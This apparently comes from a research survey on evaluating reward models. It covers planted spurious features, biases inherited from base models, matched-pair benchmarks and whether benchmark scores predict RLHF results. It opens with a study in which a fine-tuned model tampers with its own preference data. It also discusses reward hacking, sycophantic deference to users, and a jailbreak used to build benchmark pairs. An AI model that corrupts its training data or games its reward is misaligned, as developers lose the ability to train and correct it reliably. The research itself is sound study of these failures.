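Developers usually collect comparisons between answers written by the model they are about to train. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that such a model can introduce a misleading correlation into the comparisons. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, with about equal probability. Following the usual procedure, they then had the model write four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst.

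In 41.2% of the pairs only the winner contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the loser did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The judges were not rewarding the keyword itself, since GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without it in 79% of pairs that were otherwise alike. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning on that reward model then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

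A rise in the keyword does not by itself prove that the reward model is at fault. In a variant without the trigger words, 45% of the model's answers contained the keyword, rising to 65% when the reward model picked the better of two answers and 97% when it picked the best of 16. A perfect judge of quality that gave the keyword no weight could produce a similar rise if every answer with the keyword were better than every answer without it. It would pick an answer with the keyword whenever at least one was available, which is 70% of the time with two answers and nearly always with 16. Hahm and colleagues confirmed the point with four independent reward models, which scored answers with the keyword slightly lower in matched pairs but still made the keyword more common when used to select answers.

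To isolate the reward model's contribution, they used the tampered comparisons to train rewards for two ordinary language models whose good answers were no more likely than their bad ones to mention "AI". The share of answers with the keyword rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The corrupted reward therefore had a real effect, but it was much smaller than the headline result.

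Even a weak correlation was enough to make the keyword more common. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the rest, choosing the best of 16 raised its frequency from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the frequency did not rise. In another test, the researchers mixed tampered pairs into ordinary preference data, and tampering with just 5% of the pairs produced an increase comparable to that from the fully tampered set.

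Hahm and colleagues tested three general methods for making reward models robust: RRM, InfoRM and WARM. Unlike the remedies of Wang, Ng and Moya, these methods don't target a known spurious feature. RRM, developed by Liu and colleagues, mixes answers from different prompts. Under reinforcement learning, RRM held the keyword to at most 67% of answers and InfoRM held it to 59%, but their answers beat the original model's only 70% and 64% of the time. WARM's answers won more than 90% of the time, but the keyword reached 100% of them. The only good answers available contained the keyword, so methods that suppressed it without targeting it specifically tended to reduce quality as well.

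The labels in this study come from a judge's actual rankings, which makes them more plausible than a weighted sum of two ratings. The correlation is artificial, though, because the researchers deliberately trained it into the model. They say it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces a similar one.

### What the base model contributes

A benchmark builder controls the comparisons but not what the reward model learned before seeing them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's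 Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

Because the ten models differed in their training data, the researchers also trained two of their own, one Llama and one Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In a separate series with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The same preference already appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words.

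Reward models rarely score one-word answers, and these experiments cover only two dimensions of value. Still, 100,000 comparisons is far more than most of the planted datasets contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on 15,000 and 30,000, and Wang and colleagues had 1,727 sycophancy examples, which they supplemented with HH-RLHF data when fine-tuning the language model. With datasets of this size, a reward model's response to a planted feature may partly reflect preferences inherited from its base model. For instance, a model that had learned in pretraining to associate emojis with carelessness would look resistant to the emoji correlation even if it had learned nothing from the comparisons.

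A builder can check for this by training the same base model on the same pairs with the correlation removed, and treating only the difference between the two reward models as the effect of planting. Ng and colleagues similarly compare each method with a reward model trained without the phrase. Repeating the comparison on a second family of base models would show whether the effect varies between families. Results from Christian and colleagues suggest that it might. The same comparisons moved their two models in opposite directions, with the Gemma model raising its scores for words about achievement and the Llama model raising its scores for words about relationships.

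## Matched test pairs for reward models already trained

Most public reward models come already trained on data that nobody controlled. Researchers can still test such a model with pairs of answers in which one is better for a known reason but a superficial cue favours the other. They count how often the model scores the better answer higher.

### Crossing correctness with style

Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so authorship could give the label away. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) took nearly all its answers from a single model, GPT-4o. Its roughly 1,300 prompts cover three kinds of task:

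- In chat, the builders used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. Human annotators confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong.
- In mathematics and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times. The builders kept one right and one wrong attempt, using known solutions and automatic tests to tell them apart.
- In safety, the right answer either refuses a dangerous request or helps with one that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

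GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a detailed one with headings and lists, the same text without the formatting, and a short summary. In chat, the correct answers averaged 423, 351 and 40 tokens. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer is longer or more formatted in three "easy" ones, and the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in three "hard" ones.

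| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Always pick the richer style | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The last row is a trivial baseline that guesses when the styles match. It averages 50%, no better than chance, because each style appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

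The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested, yet it chose the wrong answer more than half the time when that answer had the richer style. On these hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Reward models had the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones in these two areas, so style can influence their choices more.

SOLAR had the highest hard score among the 20 best models, but it did worse when the right answer was the longer or more formatted one, so it was biased towards short, plain answers. A benchmark with only hard comparisons would have rewarded that bias. The gap between the easy and hard scores therefore measures style bias better than the hard score alone.

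### Comparing reward models with people

RM-Bench penalises a reward model's bias towards formatting only when the bias leads the model to score an answer with an error above one without. When neither answer contains an error, a benchmark needs another standard for how much formatting should count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses human preferences as the standard for five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness). For each feature, it takes 100 questions and uses RATE's double rewriting, in which GPT-4o first increases the feature in an answer and then reduces it.

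Three paid participants judged each pair, except those testing vagueness. The questions in those pairs concerned research on language processing, so three of the study's authors judged them instead. The researchers then compared these choices with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork's public preference dataset.

The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. They also chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, so by this standard the preference was not a bias. Overall, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. Three general language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared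 with about half the time for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model's choice on a given pair differed from the majority vote. This averaged 39.4% across all features and models, but the votes were noisy. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties and three-way splits. It was 72% for length, 74% for flattery, 81% for structure and 86% for vagueness. Three people voting at random would score between 71% and 75%, depending on how often they declared a tie, so the majority vote on a single pair is weak evidence for length and flattery. A reward model could often differ from it without being wrong. The overall rates are more reliable because they average over many pairs.

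### Where a bias came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer had a list structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data.

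This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. All four reward models learned from the same data, so there is no model trained without the imbalance to compare them with. Some of the preferences may come from the base models, as in the experiments by Christian and colleagues. A list may also have won because its writer gave a more complete answer.

Their attempted repair is closer to an experiment. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on up to 1,000 such pairs. This in effect introduced a correlation in the opposite direction. The models then chose jargon 26 percentage points less often and vague answers 30 points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For structure and flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5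 points, though these changes were within the margin of error. The results show that a modest number of comparisons can change a reward model's response to a feature, but not that the original imbalance caused the original preference.

### Flaws at equal length

Matching the two answers in each pair on length makes other cues easier to see. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. Law, policy and compliance account for 784 of the pairs. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, drawing on examples written by language models and on existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision. The flawed answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the good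 ones.

The flaws in the legal pairs include invented or unsupported authority, missing reasoning steps, excessive agreement with the user and removed caveats that were necessary. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark. In these, the worse answer either addresses a different question or has faults that its polished writing obscures.

Eight public reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Scores differed widely between subcategories. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 scored 100% in one of the two reasoning subcategories but 21% when the flaw was a missing caveat. The best score on missing caveats was 77%, from a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model. Each legal subcategory has only about 70 test pairs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but 21% is clearly below chance.

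Scores below chance are the most informative. A reward model that couldn't distinguish good legal answers from flawed ones, and had no relevant bias, would score about 50%. One that scores 21% must favour something in the flawed answers. The obvious candidate is their confident tone, but it could also be GPT-5-mini's style, because GPT-5-mini wrote the final version of every flawed legal answer and not of the good ones. Rewriting the good answers with GPT-5-mini would help separate the two explanations.

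### Newer models and overcorrection

Liu, Bo and colleagues also reran the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, and the results show some progress since 2024. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 scored 33% in chat, 33% in code and 37% in mathematics. A model from Skywork's second series, with less than half as many parameters, scored 55%, 52% and 63%.

Part of the improvement on such tests could come from a new bias in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. For the length test, the researchers had a Llama model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each. They checked the answers, kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, and had the model write a longer version of the correct one. The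 correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477.

A reward model that ignored padding would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models did worse in that case, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

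The hedging test didn't require a language model to rewrite the answers. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others, so each pair differed only in those words. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test for flattery, the researchers had the user suggest an answer. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so an inability to answer the question could not by itself explain agreement with a mistaken user.

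| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The second column shows that the DeBERTa model's 63% in the first is not all deference to the user. The model had originally answered all of its selected questions correctly, yet it chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it. Any change to the prompt may have disrupted its rankings, perhaps because some of its original answers were lucky guesses. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case of deference, since it accepted almost all correct suggestions and most wrong ones.

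The three Skywork models share a training procedure but have different base models, and their agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%. The size of a bias therefore depends on more than the preference data.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The answers differed in content as well as style, so the correlations may partly reflect quality. Even so, they make it risky to assume that a reward model is neutral between answers written by different language models.

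### Whether the worse answer is worse

In the hedging test, a template guarantees that nothing else changes. Tests that ask a language model to write a worse answer depend on what it actually writes. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, which has six sets of 1,000 pairs, three with text alone and three with images and captions. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the worse answers. In the text sets, the pairs consist of

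- a person's short summary of a Reddit post and a summary that GPT-4o-mini had to make wordy and repetitive (length)
- the preferred reply from an existing dataset and the rejected reply, rewritten as an unhelpful list (format)
- a useful answer and a cheerful, flattering version that was supposed to contain no useful information (positivity).

Each pair in the image sets has a correct caption and an incorrect one to which GPT-4o-mini added one of the same three features. The paper's description of how the pairs were made doesn't mention a human check. Each set has 80 pairs for use as examples and 920 for testing. The paper's tests used general models as judges instead of trained reward models.

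| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instructions only | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered with examples | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |

In the last row, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations on labelled examples and inserted them into selected parts of the network.

The score of 3.9% may partly reflect GPT-4o choosing better summaries, and not just an almost complete failure to resist padding. The main text describes the worse answers as incorrect ones made longer, which supports reading the score as a failure. But according to the supplement, GPT-4o-mini summarised the post afresh in about five sentences, with an instruction not to add facts. Such a summary could be accurate and include details from the post that the person had left out.

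The gains from steering are also ambiguous. Choosing the shorter answer would nearly always be right in the length set, and choosing the answer without traces of GPT-4o-mini's style would nearly always be right in all six sets. The examples may have taught Qwen one of these rules instead of how to judge quality better.

Better-controlled benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers vague by asking GPT-4o to touch on a wider range of topics without giving detail, which also made the answers broader. In RM-Bench's hardest chat comparisons, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is paired with a formatted answer of nearly 500 that contains a factual error. The long answer is less accurate, but a reader might still learn more from it. A reward model's preference for it may reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and completeness from the benchmark builder's,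 as much as a response to a superficial cue.

### Cues in the test set's own labels

If a cue nearly always accompanies the worse answer, a reward model can score well by penalising the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds such cues automatically. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* runs these programs on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns that predict a label after correcting for the number of patterns tried. A pattern must also predict the label in examples held back from the first test.

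The researchers applied this to the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models:

- In Focus, length and formatting marked the rejected answers.
- In Safety, apologetic refusals predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161.
- In Ties, which was meant to be neutral, length had an odds ratio of 2.
- In Math, a teacherly opening predicted the label, and in Factuality, headings did.
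- In Precise IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds of a label among answers with a cue divided by its odds among answers without the cue. If half the answers without the cue have the label, the odds for those answers are 1, so an odds ratio of 2 means that 67% of the answers with the cue have the label, and an odds ratio of 161 means that 99.4% do.

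How much a rule based on the cue would score depends on how common the cue is. If exactly one answer contains a perfectly reliable cue in a share c of pairs, a rule that follows the cue and otherwise guesses has an accuracy of

c + (1 − c) / 2.

That is 55% if the cue separates a tenth of the pairs and 90% if it separates four fifths. An odds ratio of 161 for a rare phrase could therefore matter less than a much smaller odds ratio for length.

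Refusing is the right response to a dangerous request, so the refusals in Safety are not necessarily a spurious feature. But if refusals always had the same label, a rule could pick the right response without reading the request. RM-Bench guards against this by including harmless requests, so always choosing the refusal would be right for 284 of its 441 safety prompts, or 64%. When Liu, Bo and colleagues reran the hard comparisons, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 96% on dangerous requests but 52% on harmless ones, a gap that a general preference for refusals would produce.

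In Focus, the cues lower the score of a reward model that favours long, formatted answers and raise the score of one that has overcorrected. Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues class as overcorrected, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they tested it. The cues may not explain its lead, though, because its rewards across the whole benchmark still rose with length (correlation 0.27).

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on RewardBench 2, so they show only that the cues were available. In their work on text classifiers, they also removed each cue and measured how the prediction changed. The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten cues that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model, on six. Neither model was found to use the cue with the highest odds ratio, 10, but that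 cue was so rare that the test could have missed a small effect.

Finding no cue in Precise IF is encouraging but doesn't prove there isn't one. The method detects only patterns that can be expressed in a line of code, such as word counts, headings and particular phrases. It would miss a difference in tone or the recognisable style of the language model that wrote the rejected answers.

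## Whether benchmark scores predict what happens when a reward is optimised

Matched pairs show which of two given answers a reward model prefers. But developers use reward models to pick the best of many answers or to train a language model to score higher. Both uses favour answers that the reward model scores too highly, including kinds of answer that are missing from its test set. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, a reward model with 93% test accuracy produced a policy that succeeded 1% of the time.

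### Two ways to optimise a reward

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. Many small adjustments can still add up to a large change, so developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from the original model.

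The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its original probability, then average over answers. For best-of-N sampling there is a formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N.

This gives 1.8 for 16 samples, 2.5 for 32 and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-N can only return answers that the original model wrote, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

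### The gold-model experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to stand in for the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

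They set the original policy's gold score to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α is the gain per unit of distance before any losses, and β determines how quickly the losses grow. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

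Suppose, with invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-N then peaks at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Using 16 samples already gives 79% of the maximum gain, so a study that uses 16 may stop long before the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

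They link α to noise. If a proxy's score equals the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance as that reward, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. Such noise slows the rise in the gold score but does not make it fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore β, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. They expect a spurious feature that shares a cause with quality, such as length in the effort example, to act like noise, because selecting for it wastes part of the optimisation.

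The experiments also gave weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss do equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much training data they had. A static test was therefore a fair guide in this setting, where all the proxies had the same architecture and learned from one perfectly consistent judge.

### What a gold model can stand for

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The gold model can therefore stand for a complicated judge that the proxy imitates imperfectly. It also supplies unlimited labels, so researchers can vary the amount of data or the size of the proxy and see how the curve changes.

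A gold model cannot reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. If the gold model rewards padding and the proxy learns to do the same, a policy that pads its answers will score well on both, and the experiment will show no overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Both they and Eisenstein and colleagues warn that errors may be correlated across reward models. A gold model's score is therefore ground truth for what that model rewards. Before using it as ground truth for a planted feature, a builder would have to check how the gold model responds to that feature.

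### The validation studies

Other researchers have asked whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better results when someone uses them. Four studies report correlations:

- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers. Nine reward models each labelled answers to the same 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels by DPO, and users of the website Chatbot Arena voted on the copies' answers.
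- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested their benchmark against both best-of-16 sampling and PPO.
- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, asked whether the explanations that generative reward models give for their verdicts are sound.
- Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's needs.

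| Study | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labels for DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Lai and colleagues, label accuracy | 7 | PPO | Eight standard tests | 0.366 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
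| Lai and colleagues, accuracy with sound reasons | 7 | PPO | Eight standard tests | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Another model's ratings | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Another model's ratings | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The 0.72 is calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues published. The last two correlations compare rankings. The intervals come from Fisher's approximation, which takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converts back, where n is the number of reward models. Testing each reward model on thousands more pairs would measure its accuracy more precisely but would not increase n. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with narrow intervals for each model's accuracy, based on about 1,000 pairs per subject area, but these are a poor guide to the precision of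 a correlation across six models.

The studies also measure different outcomes. In the study by Frick and colleagues, the best predictor was accuracy on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the website that also supplied the final votes. If its users like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, this correlation fell slightly, while the correlations for checkable answers did not change. The figure of 0.77 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared a dozen metrics on the same nine models. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, measures outcomes by automatically scoring how similar texts are, and acknowledges that this does not fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate.

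### Strong results for selection

The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 is the most precise in the table, although its interval treats the 113 reward models as independent when some share base models and training data. The correlation also depends on which model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right, leaving few wrong answers for the reward models to reject.

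*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed PPE's data on best-of-32 sampling for 14 reward models and five sets of questions. Ranking the reward models by pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well they selected among the 32 answers, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. This test favours pairwise accuracy, because PPE draws the pairs from the same answers that the reward models choose among.

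The ranking can be good even when the reward models are of little use. In 30 of the 70 combinations, the reward model did worse than a baseline that always returned the same sample number, such as the seventh answer to every question. The analysis picked the best number in hindsight. With about 500 questions, luck alone would put that baseline roughly four percentage points above a random choice, so many of the reward models must have added very little.

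### Mixed results for training

Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the outcome tests. The runs fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same lineage and prompts, very low accuracy | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
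| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Lineage here means the series of training stages that produced a model. The three reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently after that. They had the highest benchmark scores and the best results at selection, yet they barely improved the policy.

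The correlation of 0.72 comes from the three very poor reward models, and without them it is −0.72. Among the nine in the first row it is −0.26, and their policies all finished within 1.2 points of one another. The benchmark can therefore identify a reward model that is too poor for training, but it did not usefully rank those that scored above about 50. The finding about lineage is based on only three reward models, although it held at other KL penalty strengths.

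Malik and colleagues recorded the best checkpoint from each run. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still get a good score, so their comparison is a poor test of whether a benchmark predicts overoptimisation.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar gap with an earlier benchmark, RewardBench. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce better chat performance after training, and their vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

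### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues began with two generative reward models of similar accuracy. On one set of human preferences, RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B steadily improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse while its reward kept rising.

The researchers then examined the reward models' explanations for their choices. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and the reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer but gives the answer's bullet points as the reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of answers and judged whether the reward model had identified the same decisive difference. RRM-32B failed to identify it in 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B in 40%. On the stricter score, which counts a verdict only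 if both the choice and the explanation are right, RRM-32B gets 30.6% and Qwen3-14B 44.5%.

This stricter score's large advantage as a predictor, a correlation of 0.947 compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy, depends largely on one reward model, RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues list final results for the other six reward models, and among those the correlations are 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Adding a seventh policy, trained with RRM-32B, that averaged about 54.8 reproduces both published figures. The other six policies averaged 59.3.

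The six reward models are also closely related. They are two Qwen models and two retrained versions of each, and the researchers had trained one version of each to give explanations that matched the references. The result is encouraging because it identifies a failure that ordinary accuracy did not show, but it needs repeating with unrelated reward models. A written explanation also may not reveal what determined the choice. A reward model could learn to describe the right reason while still basing its choice on the bullet points.

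### A high score from one correct position

Ma and colleagues say their benchmark correlates strongly with later performance. Its rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

They also report scores of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark correctly put InternLM2-7B first. Under their formula, a ranking of six models that put the right one first and the other five in exactly reverse order would still score 0.90. The smallest InternLM2 model came last on the benchmark but second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

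The PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions, 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. Before training, it had scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on all three. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

### Why accuracy misses some failures

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart scores are. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to all four answers in each sampled group. The training algorithm learned from reward differences within a group, so these rewards gave it little signal. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its rewards more and produced the best policy. The check covered only eight groups per judge, but it illustrates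 how a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings don't harm training and some even help. It weights errors by their likely harm, which usually improves the correlation with results after training, though the correlation can still be weak.

### Where the studies disagree

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences predicted success after training, whereas *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the policy's performance. Lai and colleagues also found a weak relationship, and Malik and colleagues found none among reward models that were good enough to use. Some of this disagreement may come from the training method. Frick and colleagues used DPO and had the reward model label a fixed set of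 answers once. Their policy therefore could not keep searching for answers that the reward model overrates, as a policy trained with PPO can.

The correlation also depends on how much the reward models vary in quality. Including very poor ones raises it, as in the 17 PPO runs, while comparing only good ones lowers it. Frick and colleagues picked popular models that did well on RewardBench and found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human votes. This is evidence against using RewardBench to choose among leading models, but it does not show that the benchmark fails to detect bad ones.

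It is also unclear how much lineage matters. Ma and colleagues used no reward models from the same family as their Qwen policy, yet PPO with InternLM2-7B raised the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.33. A difference in lineage therefore does not always prevent improvement, but nobody has run the same policy, reward models and outcome tests under both DPO and PPO to find out when it matters.

### Planted confounders remain untested

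None of the studies compared here tests whether a planted-confounder benchmark's scores predict optimisation results across many reward models. Wang, Hahm and their colleagues optimised against rewards learned from data with planted cues, but they compared only a few training methods.

The closest evidence concerns RM-Bench, which crosses correctness with style. Malik and colleagues list its scores for their 17 reward models. Without the three very poor models, the scores correlate at 0.81 with best-of-16 results and at −0.72 with PPO results. These overall scores combine easy and hard comparisons, so they do not isolate style bias. Differences in lineage also affect the PPO results.

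Best-of-N would be a misleading way to validate such a benchmark if the planted correlation also held in the answers to choose from. In the effort example, suppose all the variables are normally distributed and each rule picks the best of 16 answers. The expected true scores are:

| Rule used to select | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation turned round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 × proxy | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
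| 1.2 × proxy + 0.4 × length | 4.18 | 3.94 | 3.68 |

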